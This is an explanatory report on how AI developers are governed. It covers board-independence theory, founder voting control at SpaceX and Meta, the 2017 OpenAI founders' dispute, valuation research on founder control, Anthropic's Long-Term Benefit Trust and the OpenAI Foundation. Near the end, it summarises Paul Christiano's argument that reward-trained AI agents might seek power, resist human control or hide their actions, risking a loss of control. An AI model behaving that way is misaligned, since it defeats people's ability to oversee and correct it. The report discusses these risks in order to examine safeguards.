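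Suppose good advice is worth 6 to the chief executive, and staying in charge is worth 20. With a fairly relaxed board, speaking openly raises the chance of being overruled by 20 percentage points. The expected loss is 4, less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive talks. With a tougher board, the chance rises by 50 points and the expected loss is 10, so the chief executive keeps quiet. As a result, the tougher board is more willing to intervene but knows much less about when it should.

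Adams and Ferreira derive the exact condition. The chief executive shares information if:

V − v ≥ I × v × (b − v)

V is the variance that measures uncertainty about the best project when the board can't give useful advice, and v is the smaller variance that remains after good advice. I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and b is how much the chief executive values staying in control. The left side is the benefit of better advice. On the right, I × v is how much informing the board raises the chance of a takeover. The last bracket is the chief executive's net loss from a takeover, in which the loss of control is partly offset by getting a decision from people who know which project is best.

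If b is large enough, the chief executive stops talking to the board once its independence passes a certain level. Shareholders then have to choose between a board just below that level, which hears everything but intervenes less often than they would like, and a fully independent board, which hears nothing from the chief executive.

### When friendliness helps and when it doesn't

A friendly board is best for shareholders only when the chief executive cares moderately about control. A chief executive who cares little about control will tell even the toughest board the truth, so shareholders should have the toughest board. If the chief executive cares a great deal about control, a board would have to be so mild to get the truth that shareholders may do better with a fully independent one that finds out what it can for itself.

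That last option depends on the directors having some way to find out. When the chief executive is very likely to be the only one who knows, shareholders always do better with a board friendly enough that the executive will tell it. AI developers seem close to this case, since few directors can judge a model's test results without help. Giving directors better information could be the remedy. Adams and Ferreira expect friendliness to matter less when executives must certify the company's accounts and the board has more hard facts. They also warn that making a board more independent does little good unless it also gets better access to information.

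Companies can also separate the jobs of advising and overseeing. Germany and several other countries have two-tier boards, in which a management board runs the company and a supervisory board oversees it. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive tells the advising board everything because that board can't take over. The supervisory board can then be fully independent without discouraging the chief executive from sharing information with the advising board. The supervisory board may learn less, but in the model shareholders prefer this arrangement when the chief executive values control highly enough. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee on an ordinary board can work in a similar way.

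A separate argument favors directors who share the chief executive's aims. An adviser who wants a different result has a reason to distort the advice. A director who thinks the chief executive is too keen on speed might exaggerate a danger, and the chief executive, knowing this, will discount the warning. Advice becomes more precise as their aims converge. But directors with the same aims also intervene less often, and when they do intervene, they choose projects that are worse for shareholders. In the model behind this argument, the best board therefore often has aims between those of the shareholders and the chief executive.

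The theory is a weak defence of the control that many founders have. In the model, a friendly board can still take a decision away from the chief executive, and shareholders choose how friendly the board is. A founder whom nobody can overrule may well speak freely, but the directors can only respond with advice. The model also leaves out everyone except shareholders and managers, so a board that maximises the share price could still be far too friendly to protect people whom an unsafe AI system might hurt.

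This is difficult to test because researchers can't observe what a chief executive leaves out. Adams (2009) used a large survey of directors to examine whether the advisory role encourages chief executives to share information, and found that directors differ in how they see their roles. Directors can describe how they spend their time, but they usually don't know what information a chief executive has withheld from them.

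### When the chief executive can ask an AI system

A chief executive used to need the board or expensive consultants for a second opinion. Generative AI now offers one privately and almost for free. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, examines how this changes what directors hear.

In the new model, the chief executive finds a possible deal and then learns whether they can assess it. One who can't may ask the board for help, but asking admits weakness, and a tough enough board will use that information to replace them. Shareholders therefore need a board that is sometimes too soft to dismiss a weak chief executive, because otherwise weak chief executives will never ask for help.

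Ferreira and Li illustrate this with an example in which the board can solve 60% of the problems brought to it, the chief executive earns a bonus of 0.04 for success, and keeping the job is worth 0.048. The chief executive will ask for help only if the chance of dismissal is at most 0.6 × 0.04 ÷ 0.048, or 50%.

Suppose the chief executive has an AI system that can solve 20% of the problems that the chief executive can't. Asking the board then improves the odds of success by only 40 percentage points, so the chief executive will ask only if the risk of dismissal is lower. Because the job is safer, shareholders can also pay a smaller bonus, about 0.033, which further reduces the chief executive's reason to ask. The highest chance of dismissal at which the chief executive will still ask falls to about 28%, or to about 23% if the AI system also makes the chief executive 1.5 times as good at solving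 problems unaided.

The friendlier board hurts the company here by keeping weak chief executives it would otherwise have replaced. The chief executives gain nothing overall, because their pay falls as their jobs become safer. On balance, the company loses value if the chief executive uses AI as a substitute for the board's advice, but gains value if the chief executive uses it as a tool to become more capable.

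Ferreira and Li find that the board can be tougher if directors also use AI and it improves their advice, though directors would have to gain much more from AI than the chief executive does to undo the whole effect. Using AI to discover what the chief executive knows makes no difference in their model, because shareholders have already set pay and board toughness so that the chief executive tells the board. Larcker and colleagues hope that directors will search company records themselves. Such searches would matter more on real boards, where some chief executives hide information.

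Ferreira and Li have no data on actual boards yet. They also assume that the board still gives better advice than the AI system. Once that stops being true, a chief executive in their model has no reason to consult the directors. An AI developer might reach that point early, since its chief executive can use AI systems that the company hasn't released.

### Who can remove whom at SpaceX and Meta

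Two of the companies building the most powerful AI systems have a controller. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over his AI developer xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed its shares that June. Its two main classes of stock are Class A, which the public can buy and which has one vote per share, and Class B, which has ten. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a draft prospectus filed with the American securities regulator, Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the listing. Fortune (2026) reports that he owned about 42% of the equity and quotes a group of fund overseers who objected that other shareholders would carry most of the risk.

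SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Class B holders, voting alone, elect a majority of the directors, and all shareholders vote together on the rest. Musk could therefore sell enough stock to lose his majority of the total vote and still choose most of the board, as long as he kept most of the Class B votes. SpaceX also uses the stock exchange's exemptions for controlled companies.

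Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, as chair or from the board, and he held around 94% of Class B before the listing, according to Mint. Removing him would therefore require his own vote. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that this is uncommon even where a founder has control. Usually the board can dismiss the chief executive, and a controller who objects has to replace the board. That takes time and happens in public, so directors can at least force an open dispute.

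Shareholders can't easily go to court either. Mint reports that SpaceX used a Texas law to bar lawsuits from shareholders who together hold less than 3% of its stock. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, 3% would be worth $45 billion. SpaceX also requires arbitration, which prevents investors from combining their claims in a class action. Musk's experience at Tesla may explain these rules. Tesla has one class of shares, and an investor with just nine shares sued and won a ruling that cancelled Musk's 2018 pay package, although Musk got it back on appeal in late 2025.

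SpaceX was private until June 2026, so outsiders have seen little of how its directors argue. The xAI deal would have been a good test. SpaceX accounts for the purchase as a merger between companies under common control, meaning the same person controlled the buyer and the seller. Minority shareholders most need directors who will argue about the price in such a deal, but SpaceX's directors owed their seats to Musk.

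Meta's arrangement is closer to the ordinary one. Its Class B shares also carry ten votes each. According to its 2025 proxy statement, Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, enough to elect and remove every director. He owns roughly 14% of the shares. If he owned all the Class B stock, he could go down to just over 9% and still have half the votes. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving each share one vote, but they would lose even if they all voted in favour, because they have only about 39% of the votes.

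Meta's directors have left a fuller public record, though still a partial one. In 2016, Facebook planned to issue new nonvoting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and keep control. A committee of three independent directors negotiated with him on behalf of the other shareholders. Its members included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and early supporter of the company. Shareholders sued, and their lawyers obtained texts that Andreessen had sent Zuckerberg during a committee call, telling him how the discussion was going and which arguments were working. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

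Friendly-board theory assumes that a chief executive will tell a sympathetic director more. In this case, Andreessen, the sympathetic director, was telling the chief executive what the other directors thought, even though he met the formal tests of independence. The lawsuit protected the shareholders, rather than the committee doing so.

Some of Meta's directors have disagreed with Zuckerberg more openly. Kenneth Chenault, a former chief executive of American Express, left the board in 2020 after disputes over governance and political content, according to the Wall Street Journal. His departure removed an experienced critic from the board but did not reduce Zuckerberg's voting power.

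### The founders of OpenAI argue about control

Musk had made much the same case for control at OpenAI nine years before SpaceX listed. By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money for the computing power they needed, so Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever began discussing a for-profit company. Brockman ran much of the organisation day to day and Sutskever led its research. The four also discussed who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work, if they succeeded in developing it.

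Litigation between Musk and OpenAI has made many of their emails public. In one, dated 13 September 2017, Musk proposed a board on which the three other founders would hold three seats, elected by ordinary shareholders, and the first investors would appoint four members. He would be by far the largest of those investors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to about 12 people, or 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world, and he wanted every member to understand technology and have sound morals.

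A board of 12 or 16 in which Musk appointed four people would have been fairly balanced. But his proposal also required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member, so any two directors could block an appointment. Musk's four could therefore have kept their majority indefinitely by holding the board at seven. The others could have blocked his candidates too, but they started out in the minority. The voting rule did not require Musk to give up control, though he may have fully intended to.

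Brockman and Sutskever had already looked for a compromise. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who was close to Musk, sent him their questions in late August. The two asked whether everyone else together could overrule him, perhaps through a wider board. They could apparently accept his control for two or three years, but wanted a firm guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI after that. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

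On 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, saying the two would give up equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, if working with Musk required it. But they objected to his having power that nobody could later take away. They wrote that Musk had said he didn't want to control AGI, but had shown during the talks that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

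Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, might use AGI to become a dictator. Sutskever applied the same concern to Musk, answering that it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would matter far more than any individual once it was close to AGI.

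The same email raised doubts about Altman, which suggests that the three founders were not fully united against the fourth. Brockman and Sutskever praised his advice but said they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks. They couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals.

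Musk replied the same day, saying he had had enough. He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Altman wrote back that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk left the board in February 2018, after suggesting that OpenAI join Tesla. A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, and Altman became chief executive.

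In his lawsuit, Musk says he turned down the for-profit plan and kept giving money because Altman and Brockman assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI says he wanted a for-profit as much as they did and left when he couldn't control it. In a January 2026 statement, the company said he had asked for majority ownership and told the others he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it before. It also said he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI when they discussed who would succeed him.

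Both sides can find support in Brockman's private journal, which became evidence in the 2026 trial. He asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, which fits OpenAI's account of a fight over control. He also wondered what would take him to $1 billion. That November he wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Musk's lawyers used such passages to argue that the founders were already considering this. OpenAI replied that the lawyers had quoted the passages out of context.

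The founders' emails are better evidence than either side's later account because they wrote them before anyone had sued, though they were bargaining at the time and may have exaggerated. Musk's case for a temporary controller seemed reasonable, since a new company needs quick decisions and he would supply much of the money. Brockman and Sutskever accepted a good deal of his argument, but they disagreed with him about whether to rely on his intention to give up control or to set a date in writing.

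### Are founder-controlled companies worth more?

In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), the largest test of founder control in young companies, Noam Wasserman examined whether a founder was still chief executive and whether the founders still controlled the board at 6,130 American start-ups. Each form of control was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. If the two effects compound, a company whose founders kept both would be worth roughly 31% to 39% less than one whose founders gave up both.

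Wasserman explains this as a dilemma. A founder needs money, staff and contacts to grow a company, and the people who can provide them want power in exchange. A founder who refuses keeps more control, but of a smaller company. Musk's position in 2017 was unusual because he could supply the money himself.

The result doesn't show that taking control from a founder makes a company better. A struggling start-up may be unable to attract an investor who wants a say in running it, in which case low value causes founder control. The valuations are also prices that investors agreed to pay, and an investor who gets control of the board will probably pay more for the same company, even if it makes the same decisions afterwards. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the founders of the most promising companies can keep control and still raise money. Nobody can randomly assign founders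 to lose control of their boards, so it is hard to say how much of the 17% to 22% would remain without these biases.

Founders look better in studies of large listed companies. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach (2009) calculated that investing equally in every large American company run by its founder between 1993 and 2002 would have beaten the market by about 8% a year, after adjusting for standard measures of risk. The advantage fell to about 4% after he adjusted for differences between the companies and their chief executives. But the sample included only founders who had lasted long enough to run large companies, and a founder can run a company without controlling its votes.

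Villalonga and Amit (2006) separated the effect of a founder's presence from the effect of control devices such as dual-class shares. Among Fortune 500 companies from 1994 to 2000, family ownership added value when the founder was still chief executive, or was chair with a hired chief executive. Dual-class shares and other devices for keeping control reduced that premium. This suggests that investors value the founder's presence more than the founder's protection from being outvoted, and someone could argue for keeping a founder in a leading role without defending that protection.

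Research on dual-class shares supports the same conclusion, although less strongly. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick examined American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002, which are useful to study because they separate insiders' financial stake from their votes. Company value rose with the insiders' stake and fell as their voting power grew. A controller who owns 60% of a company bears most of the loss from a bad decision, while one with 60% of the votes and 14% of the shares leaves most of the loss to other shareholders.

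The researchers then tried to separate cause from effect. They looked for factors that make a company more likely to have dual-class shares but shouldn't otherwise affect its value, such as a person's name in the company's name. A founder who names the business after the family might want to keep control whatever its prospects. This method gave estimates of about the same size, but with much less statistical certainty.

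Some evidence favours concentrated voting power. Dimitrov and Jain (2006) followed 178 American companies that switched from one class of shares to two between 1979 and 1998. Over the next four years, their shareholders earned about 23% more than they would have on comparable investments. However, companies choose when to switch, and they may do so when they are about to grow and want to issue new shares without losing control.

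The age of the companies may explain much of the disagreement. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that dual-class companies were worth more when they first listed than similar companies with one class of shares, but that the premium disappeared within about six to nine years. One would expect this if investors are backing a particular founder's plan, because the reason for protecting the founder's control fades as the plan succeeds or fails and the founder gets older. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the American securities regulator, reported a similar pattern in 2018 among 157 dual-class companies that had listed over the previous 15 years. Seven years or more after listing, those whose special shares never expired traded at a substantial discount to those whose special shares did.

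All of these studies measure value to shareholders, so a reckless release could count as a success if it sold well. They are more useful on how long control should last, because a founder's judgement can become outdated about safety as easily as about products. An expiry date would protect a founder for some years and then require them to persuade others again. SpaceX chose not to have one. In a June 2026 letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected that Class B holders would elect 51% of the directors as long as even one Class B share existed (CII, 2026).

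## The case for boards tilted toward a public mission

Some people oppose a balanced board at an AI developer because they worry it will gradually turn the company into an ordinary business, whereas founders worry it will slow the company down. These critics would give a lasting majority to people who answer to a public mission and have no money at stake.

### Why a balanced board may still lean toward profit

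Suppose an AI developer's seven directors are two founders, two venture capitalists, an employee, a large customer and an executive from the firm that rents it computers. They argue about prices, products and hiring, and no faction has a majority. They must decide whether to release a model that would earn the company $2 billion but cause outsiders an expected $5 billion of harm. Every director represents someone who would gain from the release and none represents the people it would hurt, so the seven could share every fact they have and still approve it unanimously.

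Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023 when it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company, but members of the public can't bargain over the risks it imposes on them. Directors, even at a public benefit corporation, answer only to stockholders and are often paid partly in shares. Anthropic therefore wanted someone other than investors to choose most of its directors.

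Companies pay for some of the harm they cause, through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and Anthropic thinks that profit and public benefit are compatible in most everyday decisions. The argument for tilting a board toward a public mission is most persuasive for rare disasters so large that no company could pay for them.

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift", in which a company can come to pursue only profit even if most of its owners also care about other things. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $100 each while it runs an expensive safety programme, and would be worth $110 without it. Most shareholders would vote to keep the programme and forgo the extra $10. A buyer who plans to cut it then offers $105 a share, and will later force holdouts to sell for slightly less. Someone with a few hundred shares knows that refusing could cost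 them money and would almost certainly not save the programme. Enough people sell for the bid to succeed, and the buyer cuts the programme and gains about $5 a share.

A company can also drift from its public mission without a takeover, if its directors think their duty is to maximise the share price and never ask whether shareholders want anything else. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, applied this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. It argued that their unusual structures would probably not hold up well, because an AI developer depends on its staff and largest investors, who can pressure directors they have no right to elect.

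Hart and Zingales wanted shareholders to vote on company policy, so that owners with ethical concerns could act on them. They did not propose a mission trust. Supporters of a tilted board go further, since they want the mission to prevail even when most shareholders would prefer to make more money.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed in October, shows how the company's five classes of common stock largely separate voting power from financial stake.

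| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

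*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders' votes decide who fills the other three seats. Outside shareholders can now vote on those three seats too. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected one of the three on their own. Anthropic had created a seat for investors in 2023 so that the board would hear from them directly.

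The trust's hold on its fourth seat may be weaker than its hold on the other three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's copy of a news report, describes three directors whom the trust elects outright and a fourth, the board's seventh member, whom it nominates. Appointing or removing that director also requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which, according to the report, the founders will probably control. The prospectus's summary is compatible with this, since it gives the trust authority over its directors only "generally". If the report is right, the board is a little like an arbitration panel, where each side picks its own members and both must accept the one who can break a tie.

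A single vacancy can change the outcome of a vote on a board this evenly divided. Jay Kreps, one of the directors appointed by the trust, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust had not replaced him five months later. With Kreps on the board, the trust's appointees could outvote the other directors four to three. After he left, the same disagreement would have produced a three-three tie, which the charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break unless he had a conflict of interest.

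### Seven founders with one vote each

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Daniela Amodei is the company's president and chairs its board. Financial Express explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the company's single Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore decide a general shareholder vote.

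This is weaker control than Musk has at SpaceX, because Dario Amodei needs three colleagues to agree with him. But seven voters decide better than one only if they make different mistakes. These seven left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed united since, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Some of them met more than a decade ago. Their shared history may help them speak frankly to one another, but it has probably also taught them to think about AI in much the same way.

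Anthropic's founders' 50.1% share of the votes doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own, and issuing new shares doesn't dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. They could sell most of their stock and keep their votes. Researchers who study dual-class companies worry about this gap between stake and power. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so they have less to gain personally from a reckless release than most controlling shareholders would, though they could still want to beat competitors.

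Together, the trust and the founders block the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales described. Nobody can buy control of Anthropic from its small shareholders, because those shareholders don't have control. The company remains exposed to pressure from staff, business partners and competitors.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust elects most of the board. This status exempts Anthropic from the requirement that its nominating committee consist of independent directors. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee, which gives her a say in who joins the board. The audit and compensation committees are fully independent.

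At the time of the filing, the lead independent director on Anthropic's board was Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members were then Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, an official in the first Trump White House. The committee has no specialist in AI safety, unlike the one Fan and Nguyen proposed. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows a good deal about deciding when a risky product is ready, but he would depend on others to explain how an AI system might deceive its testers.

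Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Anyone trying to take over the board through shareholder votes would then have to win more than one election, and the trust would still have its seats.

### What the trustees can do

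The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit notes in its account of the prospectus. But they can elect directors who might, and remove directors who won't. They also advise the board and management on major decisions, especially about the risks of AI.

Much of what outsiders know about the trust's internal rules comes from *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. The three lawyers were Anthropic's outside counsel when it designed the trust, so their account is well informed but not neutral. Two of them are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which also worked on the 2026 prospectus.

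According to Morley and his co-authors, the trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may sometimes refuse, for example to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also warn the trustees before certain major actions, and loops gives two examples from the charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The warning gives the trustees time to act through their directors. These rights should make them less dependent on what the chief executive chooses to tell them, although the trustees have to know what to ask for.

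Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term and needs the other trustees' support to stay for another. The lawyers present this as a form of accountability, but it could also discourage dissent, because a trustee who loses the others' support can be removed within a year.

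### Slow appointments and a change of trustees

Anthropic first wrote a version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and expected it to elect its first director in 2023. The first director, Kreps, joined in 2024, and Hastings followed in 2025. When Narasimhan joined in 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. That was within the four years the company had set for reaching a majority, but Kreps left soon afterwards.

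Some of this delay was deliberate. In 2023, Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks become more important as its effects on society grow. It also wanted time to correct an untried design. This reasoning explains why the trust gained its powers gradually, but not why it left seats empty once it had the right to fill them.

The trust has also been short of trustees. It began with five, but Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano the following April, and the company's announcements suggest that it had not returned to five by October 2026. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining as Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson left. Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July. Cuéllar left in August,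 and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, took one of the two empty places in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

The first five trustees came from a fairly small circle. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history in national security. Bahl and the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, ran global health organisations, and Robinson led a group that supported effective altruism. Only Shah remains, and he now serves with Bernanke, Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank and previously worked at the State Department and the National Security Council.

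These trustees know about a wider range of subjects than the first group and would be harder to accuse of belonging to one movement. Bernanke, for example, might ask what happens to wages if a release succeeds, while Fontaine might ask who will try to steal the model. However, none of the four made a career in AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. If the company's engineers told them that a model was safe, the trustees would need outside help to find any flaw in the argument. The remaining vacancy would be a good place for someone who could find such flaws without that help.

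Cuéllar's departure also raises the question of whether the prospect of a job at Anthropic could influence a trustee, because he left to become the company's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic explained when Bernanke joined that trustees own no shares in the company, take no part in its profits and receive pay only for their time. These terms remove the obvious reason to favour investors, but they do little about the prospect of a senior job, which might matter more to some trustees than a few shares would. Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar had the job in mind when he acted as a trustee, but a ban on joining the company for a year or two after leaving the trust would make such concerns easier to dismiss.

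### Objections to the trust

Some critics worry about the founders' role in choosing the first trustees, because those trustees later chose their successors. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The designers wanted some closeness, and Morley and colleagues describe a balance between independence and a good working relationship. Morley and colleagues compare the trust to a nonprofit hospital, whose directors also choose their successors.

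Critics also object to the trust's secrecy. On 22 October 2026, a few days before Anthropic published its prospectus, the Wall Street Journal reported that the trust operated under terms the company had not disclosed. Bilanz published the article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Earlier that month, loops had complained that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement matters because it could commit the trust to choosing directors in a particular way. It may contain no such commitment, but a company that asks the public to rely on a safeguard should publish its terms.

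The rules for changing the trust attract the most suspicion. In 2023, Morley and his co-authors described three routes. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to this last route because neither the company nor its lawyers had specified how large that majority must be, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a few big investors could abolish the trust.

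The designers defend this as a failsafe. They considered the trust an experiment and thought stockholders needed some protection if the trustees misused their powers. The required majority also grows over time, as the technology becomes more powerful and the company learns how well the trust works.

The founders' new votes could change how the failsafe works. If their 50.1% counts toward the majority needed to override the trustees, other shareholders can never do it on their own, but the founders might with some help. If the threshold were 75%, for example, they would need about half of the remaining votes. They might not have that option, though. In the September 2026 charter, loops found nothing that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust's unpublished agreement. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure is now very difficult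 because several parties would have to agree.

Beneficiaries can usually sue to enforce a trust, but this one serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries. The agreement therefore gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. This seems to be a normal use of Delaware law and should matter only if trustees break the rules. Still, the people who can sue might find the trustees too cautious, while someone who thinks the trustees have neglected the public has no obvious way to bring a case.

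### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI has a nonprofit parent instead of a trust like Anthropic's. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director, so the other shareholders elect none.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware. They agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of commitments, which California set out in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement.

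Under one commitment, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on matters of safety and security, rather than balancing it against other interests as directors of a public benefit corporation usually must. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because the company needed the revenue would break that rule, though the violation would be hard to prove if the director gave another reason.

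Another commitment concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board and not the company's. The committee can review how OpenAI develops and releases its models, require changes to safety procedures, and halt a release even when the model has met the company's own risk thresholds. That is a more specific power than any the prospectus summary describes for Anthropic's trustees, who must work through directors. Normally, though, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to change that decision.

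Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they appoint and supervise themselves. Altman was a member of both boards when the restructuring took effect. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she thought it would be hard for directors on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

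OpenAI's commitments deal with part of this problem. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, though he can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI also promised that within a year the Foundation would have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. This gives the Foundation some independent opinion, but two directors can't outvote the rest of its board.

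The Foundation's stake in OpenAI grows by about $26 billion for every $100 billion added to the company's value, and the Foundation can spend that money on medical research or other good causes. So even a director with no shares and no interest in personal wealth could honestly conclude that a profitable release serves the mission. Anthropic's trustees don't face this temptation in the same form, because the trust's share has no economic value.

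### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's nonprofit board

In September 2026, Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. He worked at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center.

Christiano (2026) gives his reasons in a short statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks there is a meaningful risk that people will permanently lose control of AI systems very soon, and that most people could die as a result. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If those figures are consistent, he expects the risk to rise to about 6% in each of the second and third years. He warns that the numbers express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

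Christiano's argument has two parts. First, AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, and each improvement would then provide more and better automated researchers to make the next one. OpenAI has predicted that it might have such systems within 18 months, while Christiano thinks they could take from several months to several years. Once AI systems can do all this work, he thinks six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the world has seen in nearly a decade.

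Second, developers train AI agents by rewarding them for results. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power, resist human control or hide what it has done, because that leads to more reward. Christiano reads recent incidents as evidence that this worry is more than theoretical. If capabilities improved rapidly, researchers would have less time to fix the problem, and failure would do more harm.

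He doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it considerably by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence with others. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

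### Disagreement or a new orthodoxy?

Both structures are designed to make appointment power lopsided, but whether the boards' outlook is also lopsided depends on whom the trustees and the Foundation choose. A majority that agrees about the mission could still disagree about how dangerous a particular model is. That might even be the best arrangement for useful argument, because people with the same goal have less reason to hide what they know, and the hidden-profile experiments found that disagreement helps such groups. The risk is that board members who all support the mission will also have learned what to fear from the same few people.

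Anthropic's trust has avoided that danger so far by choosing mostly senior executives. Kreps ran a data software company, Hastings came from entertainment, Liddell from finance and government, and Narasimhan from medicine. The directors who worry most about catastrophe may well be the Amodeis, whom the trust didn't choose. If so, the appointees are more likely to question the founders' outlook than to enforce a stricter version of it, and a company with a public mission could end up with a fairly conventional board majority. Anthropic's announcements don't settle the matter, because companies don't use them to list a new director's disagreements with management. When it introduced Narasimhan, for example, Anthropic said he shared its conviction about AI's value in health care.

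Anthropic's directors also come from two separate sources, the founders and the trustees, while OpenAI's do not. Neither group can fill all of Anthropic's seven seats. If the founders do have a veto over the seventh director, the trust's majority is less secure than its supporters hoped, but each side has more reason to persuade the other.

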